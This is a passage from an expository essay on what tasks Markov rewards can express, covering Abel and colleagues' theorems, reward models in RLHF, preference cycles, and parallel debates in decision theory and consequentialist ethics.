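In the two rooms with γ = 1/2, suppose only 11 and 12 are acceptable. The fringe is 21 and 22. Giving 11 and 12 the same value requires equal rewards for both actions on the right. The largest possible ε is 4/3, which the program reaches with a reward of 1 for action 1 on the left and 0 for action 2. For the XOR task, the fringe is 11 and 22. Their values must both be at least ε below those of 12 and 21, but the two pairs of values have the same sum, so ε can't be more than 0.

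The procedure can ignore unacceptable policies outside the fringe because, as an earlier section explained, changing one state's action at a time can turn any policy into an optimal one without lowering the value along the way. A path of such changes from an acceptable policy to an unacceptable one would have to pass through the fringe, where every policy is worse than the acceptable ones, so the optimal policy must be acceptable. A path from any unacceptable policy to the optimal one must also pass through the fringe, so no unacceptable policy is better than the best fringe policy.

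This saves a great deal of work, because an environment with 20 states and 4 actions has about 1.1 trillion deterministic policies, while the fringe of a single acceptable policy has only 60. For rankings of policies or trajectories, the program uses one constraint for each comparison in the ranking. The running time is polynomial in the size of the problem, but that size includes the designer's list of policies or comparisons, and a complete ranking of a trillion policies is impractically long. The designer must also know the environment's transition probabilities. Someone with this information could often give the agent an acceptable policy directly, so the procedure is perhaps most useful for checking whether a Markov reward can express a task.

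The procedure also needs rewards that can take any value in a range. Abel and colleagues prove that for policy rankings, the problem becomes NP-hard if each reward must be 0 or 1 and depends only on the next state, so it is at least as hard as a large class of problems for which no known method is always fast.

The proof turns a logic puzzle into a reward-design problem in which every reward must be 0 or 1. The puzzle is to decide whether each of several variables can be made true or false so that a list of conditions holds, such as "at least one of x, y and z is true". Each variable gets two final states, one for true and one for false, and the agent makes a single choice between actions that lead to final states at random. One action leads to a variable's two states with equal probability. The ranking places this action above a guaranteed reward of 0 and below a guaranteed reward of 1,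 so exactly one of the two states must have a reward of 1. For the condition on x, y and z, another action leads to their three "true" states with equal probability. The ranking places it above a guaranteed reward of 0, so at least one of the three must have a reward of 1. A suitable reward therefore exists exactly when the puzzle has a solution. If rewards could take any value, giving each of the variables' states a reward of 1/2 would satisfy the whole ranking, whether or not the puzzle had a solution.

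### The same task in two environments

To find one reward that works in several environments, a designer can solve a single linear program that combines the constraints from all of them. Such a reward may not exist, even when the task is expressible in each environment separately (Abel and colleagues' Theorem 4.7).

In their example, the agent starts at random in room 1 or room 2. In one environment, action 1 keeps the agent where it is and action 2 moves it to the other room. In the other, the effects are swapped. Alice wants the agent to take action 1 in room 1 and action 2 in room 2. An agent that does this always ends up in room 1 in the first environment and in room 2 in the second. A state-only reward must therefore be higher for room 1 in the first environment and higher for room 2 in the second, so no single state-only reward works in both.

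A reward that depends on the action avoids the problem, because a reward of 1 for each action Alice wants works in both environments. The proof therefore covers only rewards that depend on the state alone, as Abel and colleagues acknowledge, though they suspect that similar cases exist for other Markov rewards. The earlier ranking of policies by the number of rooms in which they take action 1 confirms their suspicion for rankings. Such cases can't arise for sets of acceptable policies under the strict criterion if every policy reaches every state. If such a set is expressible in one environment, a reward of 0 for permitted actions and −1 for all others expresses it in every environment.

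Whether Alice should reward actions or states depends on what she wants to stay the same. If she cares about which room the agent ends up in, the agent should change its actions when its controls are reversed, and a reward based only on states will train it to do so.

The problem is common because designers often train agents in a simulator and then use them in the real world. Skalse and Abate give this as a reason for tasks that concern what is possible. Simulators can underestimate danger, so telling an agent to avoid any state from which it could quickly reach an unsafe one may be safer than telling it to avoid only the unsafe states. But such a task may need a different Markov reward in each environment.

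### Learning from a designed reward

The theorems don't cover how easily an agent can learn from a reward, so Abel and colleagues ran a small experiment. They used a well-known grid, four cells by three, with a wall in one cell, a goal in another and a fire in a third. The agent slips with probability 0.35 and moves at right angles to the direction it chose.

Abel and colleagues chose two extremely cautious policies as the acceptable ones. In cells next to the fire, these policies choose a move at right angles to the direction of progress, so the agent can't fall into the fire and advances only when it slips. The linear program then produced a reward for this set. They compared it with the usual reward for this grid, which is 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for entering the fire. They trained a Q-learning agent on each reward for 250 episodes of ten steps and repeated the experiment 50 times.

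The agent quickly learned one of the two acceptable policies with the designed reward, but only came close to them with the usual reward. Abel and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference between the tasks, since the usual reward makes other policies optimal. They don't consider either objective better.

The comparison favours the designed reward because it measures how closely the agent's policy resembles the policies that reward was built to produce. Those policies, which are given to the program as input, also contain a lot of information about how to act. The experiment still shows that an agent can learn from a reward produced by the program, at least in a small grid, and that "reach the goal and avoid the fire" can describe two tasks with different best policies.

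### The text so far

The opposite mistake is to conclude from the limits of Markov reward that no reward can capture what people want from a language model. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) makes a careful version of the argument behind this mistake, applied to rewards as a description of human preferences. It criticizes the view, which it attributes to *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh, Precup and Sutton, 2021), that any task an intelligent agent can accomplish can be framed as maximizing reward. It objects that this works only if the state includes all the relevant history. Otherwise, a Markov reward can't easily express preferences that extend over time, such as the wish to keep a promise.

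The attributed view is true if a task is a single deterministic stationary policy and false if it may be any set or ranking of policies. Singh and Precup co-wrote both *Reward is enough* and the 2021 paper containing the theorem. There, Abel and colleagues note that *Reward is enough* raises the further question of whether reward can produce the right kind of thinking as well as the right behaviour. Neither result answers that question.

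The 2024 paper also notes that letting utility depend on the whole history makes it possible to express promises, but also allows trivial explanations of behaviour. For example, a shopper's purchases can be explained by a utility of 1 for exactly the purchases they made.

A promise is a problem for Markov reward only if the state doesn't record it, and a language model's state usually does. The standard training procedure is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the language model trains on scores from a reward model fitted to people's comparisons, as described earlier. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, points out that it works on whole responses instead of single tokens. Researchers describe it as a decision problem in two main ways:

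- The action is the next token and the state is all the text so far, including the system prompt, the user's prompt and everything the model has written. *Hista and Numca* (2026) uses this description, with no discounting and a reward only at the end of the response.
- The action is the whole response and the state is the prompt. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026), many methods use this simpler description and treat each prompt as a separate problem.

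Some methods also score intermediate reasoning steps. In *TDRM* (2025), for example, the reward model scores partial solutions as well as final answers, but the state is still the full text so far.

Suppose we want a response to use either British or American spelling throughout and don't mind which. This resembles the task "always move in the same direction", which no Markov reward expresses if the state is only the agent's position. Likewise, no Markov reward would express the spelling task if the state were only the last word. But the state here is all the text so far, so it still contains "colour" when the model later writes "favour" or "favor". A reward of 1 for a finished response with consistent spelling is therefore Markov, and it gives both spellings equal value.

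When the state is the text, the environment is tree-shaped, because only one sequence of tokens leads to each text. Any reward that depends on the history of a conversation is then Markov. For the same reason, a designer can change the rewards to discourage risk. If the reward comes only at the end, the designer can replace a positive score with its logarithm or any other function of it. The designer needs to know only the finished text, so Skalse and Abate's objection that such solutions require detailed knowledge of the environment is weak here.

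An agent that uses the whole history as its state never returns to the same state, but this problem also matters less here. A language model can apply what it learned from one text to similar texts, which an agent with a separate entry for each state can't do.

The limits of Markov reward can apply again if the reward model receives less information than the language model does. For example, if its input is only the last message of a long conversation, the reward can't depend on whether the language model kept a promise made in the first message. The designer can fix this by giving the reward model the earlier messages.

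### Judging one response at a time

Skalse and Abate note that most methods for learning rewards fit a single Markovian reward function, and warn that this is often the wrong kind of model. For language models, the Markov condition usually does little harm. But the theorem about sets of policies still applies to the larger environment, and people may want some of the tasks it excludes.

Suppose a company will accept a model that jokes about both of two rival politicians or about neither, but not about only one. Half of the users ask for a joke about the first politician and half about the second. As in the earlier coin-toss example, the two fair policies have the same total value as the two biased ones, so no reward for single conversations can make both fair policies better than both biased ones. This holds even if the reward model takes the whole conversation as input, because fairness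 here depends on what the model does in two separate conversations.

The company can avoid this problem by choosing one of the fair policies, such as refusing both requests, and rewarding only that. This is a good use of the result that any single deterministic policy maximizes some reward. But under this reward, refusing one request and joking about the other is only half as bad as joking about both, so a partly trained model may still be biased. The company could also score pairs of conversations together, so that the reward can depend on how the two compare.

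### Preferences that go in a circle

A different limit applies even when the reward model sees everything relevant. Suppose users can get a brief, a friendly or a thorough answer to a question, and that they form three equal groups:

| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Brief | Friendly | Thorough |
| 2 | Friendly | Thorough | Brief |
| 3 | Thorough | Brief | Friendly |

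Two thirds of users prefer the brief answer to the friendly one, two thirds prefer the friendly answer to the thorough one, and two thirds prefer the thorough answer to the brief one. No three scores can match these majorities, because the brief answer would have to score higher than the friendly one, the friendly one higher than the thorough one, and the thorough one higher than the brief one. This pattern, called a Condorcet cycle, violates transitivity, one of the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, so a history-dependent reward doesn't help.

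Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that, without ties, a reward model can match the majority on every pair of responses if and only if there is no Condorcet cycle. They estimate by simulation that about 6% of all possible mixtures of opinion over three responses are cyclic. They also prove that if at least three people each rank n responses at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as n grows. This still holds if some responses are more popular than others, provided the differences in popularity stay within fixed bounds.

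These assumptions probably make cycles look more common than they are. Real differences in popularity can be very large, since almost everyone would, for example, rank a correct answer above gibberish. A cycle among some responses may also do no harm. In another of Liu and colleagues' examples, three responses form a cycle but a fourth beats each of them, so a reward model can still rank the best response first. Under their random model, however, a response that beats all others is increasingly unlikely to exist as the number of responses grows.

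*The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) studies how much preference cycles worsen a reward model's fit. Reward models usually assume that the probability of preferring one response to another is 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. To predict a two-thirds majority, d must be log 2 ≈ 0.69. Predicting all three majorities in the cycle would require differences that add up to about 2.08, but the score differences around a cycle must add up to 0. The best compromise gives all three responses the same score and predicts an even split on every pair.

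Dong and colleagues divide a reward model's error into two parts. One part comes from treating different responses as the same, and the other from preference cycles among the responses the model distinguishes. A model with a more detailed representation of the text makes less of the first error but may make more of the second. They found this pattern in artificial data and in three real sets of preferences, about jokes, sushi and chatbot answers. The total error was often lowest at an intermediate level of detail. They also extend the analysis to direct preference optimization.

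If a more detailed representation keeps everything in the simpler one, as Dong and colleagues assume, a reward model can ignore the extra detail and keep the total error just as low. A higher total error must then come from how the reward model was trained or from limits on the rewards it could use.

Two recent studies count cycles directly, though not in people's preferences. *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026) tested language models as judges of long answers and found cyclic judgments at rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama-4 and 15.3% for Gemini-2.5. If such judges supply the training comparisons, no single score can match all their choices. *Beyond Arrow* (2026) compared language models on 57 subjects, using measures such as accuracy, speed and length of answer. When a majority of three measures decided which of two models was better, 51 subjects had at least one cycle. But a subject counted if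 a single cycle turned up among many combinations of models and measures, so this figure doesn't measure how common cycles are.

Combining preferences that are each consistent can also produce cycles, as in the table. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) proposes that cycles in a language model's own choices may arise this way, from several competing orderings. If the reward model knew which group a user belonged to, it could represent that group's ranking exactly. This resembles adding memory to the state. But if everyone must get the same answer, someone still has to decide how to weigh the groups. Leike and colleagues deliberately set that question aside by considering one agent with one user.

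Other methods learn preferences between pairs of responses instead of a score for each. They can represent any cycle of preferences, but comparing every pair among 100 responses takes 4,950 comparisons, while scoring them takes 100 evaluations. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) notes that the number of comparisons grows quadratically and proposes separating preferences into a part that a score can represent and a cyclic part.

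Another pairwise method, Nash learning from human feedback, looks for a policy that does as well as possible against whichever policy people would most often prefer to it. For the three groups, the solution gives each kind of answer a third of the time. Users then prefer it in exactly half of their comparisons with any alternative. As an earlier section showed, expected reward can't make this random policy uniquely optimal.

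A reward model that gives all three answers the same score may be a reasonable guide, because the groups are the same size and nothing in the table favours one answer. With equal scores and a penalty for departing from the reference policy, the language model keeps giving the three answers as often as it did before. But small errors in the scores can have large effects if the penalty is weak. Suppose the reference policy gives each answer a third of the time, β = 0.01, and the brief answer scores 0.05 more than the others. The best policy then gives the brief answer almost 99% of the time, although two thirds of users would rather have the thorough one.

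## The same problem in decision theory and ethics

The circular preferences in the previous section came from disagreement among three groups of users, but one person's choices can also be circular. Philosophers who tried to explain such choices encountered the triviality problem independently of reinforcement learning. If people may describe their options in as much detail as they like, every pattern of choice counts as consistent. Moral philosophers have a similar dispute over whether every moral theory requires people to maximize something.

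### Maurice's holidays

David Hume held that no preference is irrational in itself, not even a preference for the destruction of the world over a scratched finger. John Broome's *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993) distinguishes two versions of this view. An extreme Humean allows any combination of preferences. A moderate Humean agrees that no single preference is irrational but thinks that some combinations are, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A. Moderate Humeans usually use the axioms of decision theory to determine which combinations are irrational.

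Broome argues that the moderate position is unstable. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, retells the main example. Given a choice between staying at home and visiting Rome, Maurice stays at home because cities bore him. Given a choice between Rome and mountaineering, he visits Rome because mountains frighten him. Given a choice between mountaineering and staying at home, he goes mountaineering because he thinks it would be cowardly to stay. He doesn't see choosing Rome over the mountains as cowardly, because it strikes him as cultured. As with the three groups of users, no assignment of one number to each option can match these choices.

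Yet Maurice seems reasonable. The usual response is to describe the outcomes more finely, so that staying at home means one thing when he has turned down Rome and another when he has turned down mountaineering. Four numbers then fit all three choices:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Home, having turned down Rome | 3 |
| Rome | 2 |
| Mountaineering | 1 |
| Home, having turned down mountaineering | 0 |

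Unfortunately, the same method works for any circular preferences. If someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, we can split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". Filipović imagines an investor called Herb whose only aim is a high return. Herb prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, because he hates the thought of buying certain shares when certain others are on offer. Splitting Fiat in the same way makes Herb's preferences as consistent as Maurice's.

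*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) discusses a well-known mistake that free description can also excuse. A disease will kill 600 people unless someone acts. Most people would rather save 200 for certain than take a one-third chance of saving everyone. But most would also rather take a one-third chance that nobody dies than accept 400 certain deaths. These are the same two options in different words. The answers conflict only if "200 people are saved" and "400 people die" count as the same outcome.

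If every such distinction is allowed, no choices can violate transitivity. Broome's worry is therefore close to the objection Shah later raised in the debate about coherence and goals.

### Broome's restriction

Broome's solution, in *Weighing Goods* (1991), is to treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Alternatively, we can let people distinguish outcomes however they like but require them to be indifferent between outcomes that don't differ in that way. Broome regards these as essentially the same condition.

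If staying at home is cowardly when the alternative is mountaineering, Maurice has a reason to prefer one way of staying at home to the other. He may therefore count them as two outcomes, which makes his preferences transitive. Herb has no such reason, because the return on Fiat shares doesn't depend on which other shares he turned down. Fiat is therefore a single outcome, so Herb's preferences are circular and transitivity rules them out as irrational.

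This restriction requires a judgment about which preferences are rational before we can check whether they are consistent. A moderate Humean can't accept that, since it means some individual preferences are irrational. Broome concludes that moderate Humeans must either become extreme Humeans or stop being Humeans.

Filipović objects that Broome gives no workable test of which differences count. Suppose that if Maurice stayed at home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and that his reason is that he would feel silly doing so after turning down the real thing, rather than that staying would be cowardly. To decide whether feeling silly makes staying at home a worse outcome, we need to know whether it is rational for him to mind, which is what the test was supposed to determine. And if feeling silly counts, it's unclear why Herb's hatred shouldn't count too.

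A defender of Broome could reply that a principle may decide some cases without deciding all. Under this one, someone who wants only a high return is clearly wrong to distinguish between two purchases with the same return, which is enough to give transitivity some content. But Herb also has strong feelings about the pairings, and dismissing those feelings requires judging which feelings are reasonable. Broome accepts this because the theory in *Weighing Goods* is about what is good, and an outcome's goodness needn't depend on how the chooser feels about the alternatives.

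Mamou thinks Broome is asking decision theory to do another theory's job. On this view, a decision theorist starts from a description that already includes everything the person cares about, and only then applies the axioms. The theorist may not change the description because the result was unwelcome. Filipović points out that this doesn't exclude much. Herb cares about what Fiat is paired with, so his description contains two Fiat outcomes from the start.

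### Choices that nobody can make

*Rational preference* (Dreier, 1996) defends decision theory as a Humean account of practical rationality. Dreier replies to Broome that transitivity still constrains preferences between outcomes that nobody could choose between.

Maurice's four outcomes form six pairs, and his choices settle only three of them. He can never choose, for example, between mountaineering and "home, having turned down Rome", because if he stays at home when the alternative is mountaineering, he has turned down mountaineering, not Rome. But he can imagine the comparison by asking whether he would stay at home if there were nothing cowardly about it. Transitivity requires the answer to be yes, because he prefers staying at home in that way to Rome, and Rome to mountaineering. Dreier counts him as irrational if the answer is no, or if he hadn't noticed that his choices went in a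 circle and doesn't care about the difference between the two ways of staying at home.

Mamou replies with the case of Mauricette, who makes the same choices for other reasons. She loves skiing, so she prefers the mountains to home, and she likes Rome even more. But visiting Italy when she could have stayed at home makes her homesick, so she prefers home to Rome. Nothing suggests that she would prefer home to the mountains in any imagined situation. She therefore fails the test that Maurice passes, though she seems just as reasonable. The obvious repair is to split Rome, not home, into two options, so that her order from best to worst is Rome (having turned down mountaineering), mountaineering, home, Rome (having turned down home). Mamou accepts that Dreier could test all the imaginary comparisons, but thinks this demands too much of someone who only wants to choose a holiday.

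Filipović's more damaging objection is that Herb can pass the test too. He only has to feel strongly enough about the pairings to rank the imaginary outcomes in the right order, and passing the test is no reason to call that ranking rational.

Dreier shows that transitivity can be a real constraint on what a person cares about, but it still doesn't constrain what they do, because nobody will ever see Maurice make the three comparisons that could show him to be irrational. Broome likewise says that even a moderate Humean has to allow every pattern of preferences between options that people can actually choose.

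### Paying to go in a circle

Describing the outcomes more finely doesn't stop Maurice from losing money. Suppose he has booked a mountaineering trip. He pays a little to go to Rome instead, then a little more to stay home. If someone now offers him the mountaineering trip, staying home would be cowardly, so he pays a third time and ends up with the trip he had at the start.

Broome considers this unfair to Maurice, because staying at home became cowardly only when the trader made the last offer. The trader is like someone who steals a shirt and then sells it back to its owner. Filipović answers that the trader used no force or secret information, only Maurice's own preferences. One of the main arguments for transitivity is that it protects people from such trades. But this argument applies only to things that people can trade, such as a trip to Rome, and when we describe the options that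 way, Maurice's circular preferences seem reasonable.

Filipović therefore suggests keeping the coarse description and dropping the requirement that preferences always be transitive. Someone with circular preferences can avoid the loss by accepting the first satisfactory offer and then refusing to trade.

### Turning a moral rule into a value

According to act-consequentialism, an act is permissible if no available alternative has a better outcome. The best-known version, classical utilitarianism, ranks outcomes by total pleasure minus total pain. It seems to permit terrible acts, such as killing an innocent person for a small gain in the total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* describes one way to avoid this, which is to keep the instruction to maximize but change the ranking until the theory permits the same acts as some rival theory. Philosophers call this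 *consequentializing* the rival theory.

One recipe, the Footian Procedure, ranks the outcome of every act the rival theory permits above the outcome of every alternative it forbids. The outcome is everything that would be true if the agent did the act, including the fact that they did it. A broken promise can therefore make an outcome worse even if nothing bad follows from it. The procedure is the indicator reward in another setting, with 1 for permissible acts and 0 for the rest.

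Suppose a moral theory forbids killing one person even to prevent five other killings. To consequentialize it, we might try counting every killing as bad. But five killings are worse than one, so this ranking tells people to kill the one. We could count some killings as much worse than others, but no fixed weights will work for everybody. Imagine that both Ann and Ben could face a choice between these two outcomes:

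| Outcome | Killings in total | Killings by Ann | Killings by Ben |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann kills one person | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Ben kills five people | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The rule requires Ann to choose the second outcome and Ben to choose the first. No single ranking can put each outcome above the other, so the ranking has to be relative to the agent. Each agent then minimizes the killings that agent commits.

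Value may also have to be relative to time. Suppose Ann could kill one person today to stop herself from killing five tomorrow. If all her killings count equally, she should do it. Someone who thinks the rule against killing forbids this must give special weight to what Ann does now. S. A. Schroeder's *Consequentializing and Its Consequences* (2017) describes the project in terms of value that varies between agents and times. An absolute ban on lying, for example, becomes an infinite disvalue that each person should assign to their own lies. A finite penalty would not be enough, because a large enough benefit would outweigh it.

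### Brown's limits

If every moral theory had a consequentialist version, consequentialism would exclude nothing. *Consequentialize This* (Brown, 2011) shows that it excludes some theories if its ranking of outcomes has to meet certain conditions.

In Brown's model, a choice consists of an agent and a finite list of possible worlds, one for each act available to the agent. A moral theory determines which worlds on each list are permissible. The theory is consequentialist if there is exactly one ranking of all possible worlds, with ties allowed, such that the permissible worlds on every list are the ones that rank highest. Brown proves that a theory meets this definition if and only if it satisfies three conditions:

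- **Agent neutrality:** which worlds are permissible doesn't depend on who is choosing.
- **No moral dilemmas:** every list contains at least one permissible world.
- **Dominance:** if x is permissible and y is not on some list that contains both, then y is not permissible on any list that contains x.

A theory with such a ranking satisfies the conditions, which is easy to check. To prove the converse, Brown constructs the ranking from choices between two worlds. Let y be at least as good as x if y is permissible when x and y are the only options. Since there are no dilemmas, at least one of any two worlds is at least as good as the other. We still have to show that the ranking is transitive.

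Suppose it isn't. Then there are worlds x, y and z such that y is at least as good as x, and z is at least as good as y, but z is not at least as good as x. Now consider a list of all three:

1. When only x and z are available, z is impermissible, so x must be permissible. By dominance, z is also impermissible on the list of three.
2. If y were permissible on the list of three, dominance would make z impermissible when only y and z are available. But z is permissible there, so y is impermissible on the list of three.
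3. If x were permissible on the list of three, dominance would make y impermissible when only x and y are available. But y is permissible there, so x is impermissible on the list of three.

Nothing on the list is permissible, which contradicts the second condition, so the ranking must be transitive. A similar argument from dominance shows that the permissible worlds on any longer list are exactly the ones at the top of the ranking. By agent neutrality, the same ranking works for everyone.

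Several familiar kinds of theory fail one of the conditions. Absolute prohibitions can create dilemmas. If violating a right is always wrong, and someone can't avoid violating one right or another, then everything they can do is wrong.

*Satisficing* theories, which require only a good enough outcome, violate dominance. Brown's example permits any world with at least 80% of the highest well-being available:

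| Well-being in the available worlds | Minimum required | Permissible |
|---|---|---|
| 100, 80, 120 | 96 | 100, 120 |
| 100, 80, 60 | 80 | 100, 80 |

The first choice requires the world with 100 to rank above the world with 80. The second requires them to tie.

Theodore Sider's self–other utilitarianism also violates dominance. It permits an act if the outcome has the highest total well-being, either for everyone or for everyone except the agent, so people may sacrifice their own interests. Suppose an agent can choose between three outcomes, in which the well-being of the agent and one other person is (1, 1), (0, 1) or (1, 0). The first two are permissible. The third isn't, because it has a lower total than the first and is worse for the other person. But if (1, 1) is no longer available, the other two have equal totals and both are permissible. Unlike Brown, the Stanford Encyclopedia of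 Philosophy allows an act-consequentialist theory to use two rankings at once, so it counts Sider's theory as act-consequentialist.

The rule against killing violates agent neutrality. Making the ranking relative to the agent does not solve the problem, because Brown's definition requires that exactly one ranking fit the theory. Brown considers rankings of pairs, each consisting of a world and an agent. Ann only ever chooses between pairs that contain Ann, so the theory does not settle how "Ann kills one, from Ann's position" compares with "Ben kills five, from Ben's position", and many rankings fit equally well.

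Brown insists on a single ranking because consequentialists tell us to maximize *the* good. Brown defines the good as whatever people ought to maximize, and compares it to phlogiston, which chemists once defined as the substance that burning releases. This definition didn't make their theory true, because burning releases no such substance. Similarly, someone who accepts a satisficing theory can say that the good, in Brown's sense, doesn't exist.

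Brown's case against satisficing theories seems to me stronger than the case against the rule on killing. Most philosophers who consequentialize such rules already use a separate ranking for each agent, so they have little reason to care whether rankings for different agents fit together in only one way. Brown also acknowledges that if we consider only realistic choices, two people may never be able to choose between the same worlds. Agent neutrality would then exclude nothing.

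One can weaken the other conditions too. Letting a world's value depend on what else is available accommodates satisficing, just as it accommodated Herb. Allowing circular rankings can accommodate dilemmas, as the philosopher Martin Peterson has suggested. If A ranks above B, B above C and C above A, then each option has a better alternative, and all three are wrong. But once all these conditions are weakened, the claim that a theory maximizes something is nearly empty. Brown considers it good news for consequentialism that some theories don't fit, because this shows that consequentialism has content.

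### Whether a restatement explains anything

Even when a moral theory has a consequentialist version, critics object that this version doesn't explain why any act is wrong. The Footian Procedure uses the original theory's verdicts to construct the ranking, so the ranking can't be the reason for those verdicts. W. D. Ross made a related point in 1939, arguing that if a broken promise is a bad thing, it is bad only because breaking promises is wrong.

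The construction also works in other directions. A Kantian might hold that an act is right if it shows proper respect for humanity. If we add that an act shows proper respect exactly when it maximizes happiness, we get a Kantian version of utilitarianism. So the fact that a theory has a consequentialist version is no evidence for consequentialism.

Dreier accepts this in later work but draws a different conclusion. On this view, a theory and its consequentialist version are the same theory in two notations, just as 100 degrees Celsius and 212 degrees Fahrenheit are the same temperature. For Dreier, the exercise is useful because it shows that the distinction between consequentialist and other theories matters less than people think.

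Others, including Douglas Portmore, want the ranking to explain the verdicts. They hold that what a person should do depends on which outcome they ought to prefer, and they look for independent reasons for these preferences. Ann, for example, has a special responsibility for her own actions that she doesn't have for Ben's. This approach can fail to reproduce the rival theory. Suppose the theory implies that a mother should hand her daughter over to the police, but we are convinced that she ought to prefer the outcome in which she doesn't. We then have to give up one of these judgments, whereas with the Footian Procedure we would change the ranking.

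Christopher Howard objects that this explanation makes morality self-centred. He argues that the reason not to kill one person to save five is the victim's value, not the agent's wish to avoid being the one who kills. Defenders answer that the explanation can include both, because the victim's value may be why the agent ought to prefer not to kill.

Seth Lazar consequentializes moral theories to work out what they imply about risky acts. A rule against killing doesn't settle whether an act with a 1% chance of killing someone is permissible, but if we can put numbers on the outcomes, we can calculate the act's expected value. The result depends on the numbers. Suppose a successful rescue is worth 1, doing nothing is worth 0 and killing someone is worth −50. A rescue with a 1% chance of killing someone then has an expected value of 0.99 − 0.5 = 0.49, so it is better than doing nothing. If killing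 is worth −500, the expected value is 0.99 − 5 = −4.01, and doing nothing is better. Both sets of numbers lead to the same verdicts when the outcomes are certain. To choose between them, we need to know how much worse killing is under the original theory, and we can't learn that from a list of permissible and forbidden acts. An indicator reward has the same weakness when training is imperfect, since it identifies the best policy but doesn't distinguish small mistakes from serious ones.

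### How far the parallel with reward goes

Maurice's choices can be described in terms of reward. Let each pair of holidays be a state, and let Maurice make one choice before the episode ends. A Markov reward can give 1 for whichever holiday he chooses from each pair and 0 for the other. But if the reward depends only on where he ends up, no reward makes all three of his choices uniquely optimal. Whether his behaviour maximizes a reward depends on what the reward can be a function of, as it did for the agent that always moved between two rooms.

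Unlike structural restrictions such as state-only or sparse rewards, Broome's restriction depends on whether a difference is worth caring about. Maurice's and Herb's preferences have the same structure, so Broome can treat them differently only by relying on a theory of value.

The parallel with the 2021 theorem is less exact. Brown's ranking must work for every list of worlds that anyone could face, while Abel and colleagues consider one environment at a time. Any claim about expressivity has to specify whether it covers one environment or many. In a single environment, the policies form one list, and Brown's conditions are easy to satisfy. For the XOR task, we can rank policies 12 and 21 joint first and the other two joint last. Markov rewards can't produce this ranking, because the values of all four policies are built from the same four rewards. Brown's worlds don't share parts like this,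 so each can have any place in the ranking.

Satisficing fails for a different reason. In Brown's example, each choice has a suitable ranking, but no single ranking works for both. The closest counterpart for reward is a task that a Markov reward can express in each of two environments, but only if the reward differs between them.

The number of choices also affects how much we can infer from them. A consequentialist theory in Brown's sense has a verdict on every pair of worlds, so its verdicts determine the whole ranking. We can infer much less about a reward from a policy in one environment. For example, the indicator reward for policy 12 ranks 11 above 22. If we triple the reward for action 2 on the right, 12 is still uniquely optimal, but 22 now has a value of 2 and 11 a value of 4/3, so 22 ranks above 11.
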